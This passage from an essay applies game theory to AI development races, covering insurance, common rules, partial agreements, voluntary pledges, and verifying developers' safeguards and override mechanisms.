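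However, a firm cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an unchecked firm has a 0.5 percent chance each period of causing damage worth ten times its own size. Its worst outcome is bankruptcy, so it still grows by about 9.5 percent on average and outpaces a checked firm. Compulsory insurance would remove this advantage, because a fair premium of about 5 percent of the firm's size each period would leave it growing more slowly than its checked rival. But an insurer needs to know the odds to set that premium, and nobody has a long record of rare AI accidents.

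Common rules remove the advantage of commitment instead of penalizing it. Under the right-of-way rule from the first section, if everyone holds when they arrive first and yields when they arrive second, each averages 2 and nobody crashes. A newcomer committed to always holding would get 4 half of the time and −6 the other half, for an average of −1. The rule is therefore stable against such newcomers, provided that the party with the right of way does hold.

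A rule that covers only some competitors is weaker than one that covers them all. In the automation example, if five of the seven firms agreed to act as one, they would automate 45 percent of their tasks, still above the 35 percent that is best for all seven. Each of the five would also earn more by breaking the agreement. For similar reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that accept limits may lose ground to those that don't.

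A stopgap can still last a long time. If unchecked firms outside a rule start with 10 percent of the market and keep their two-point growth advantage, they need about 120 periods to reach half, or about 49 with a five-point advantage. Han and three co-authors later proposed letting developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and punishing only those who break the pledge. In their model of a short race, this produced good results for society without the harm that blanket penalties can do.

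Verification lets parties recognise each other's policies, but does not change any payoff by itself. Parties need that recognition both to refuse to yield to committed parties and to settle by coin toss. Inspectors would do better to confirm that safeguards exist than to publish how capable each developer's models are, because in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams become less careful when they learn that a rival is close behind.

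Rivals may be unable to do this for themselves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a firm cannot observe how far its competitors have automated, whereas a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records. A public inspector could check an AI system's override in the same way. But inspection could also help a developer that wanted to make threats. If every careful developer had a certificate for its override, a developer without one could use its absence to show rivals that it could not stop.
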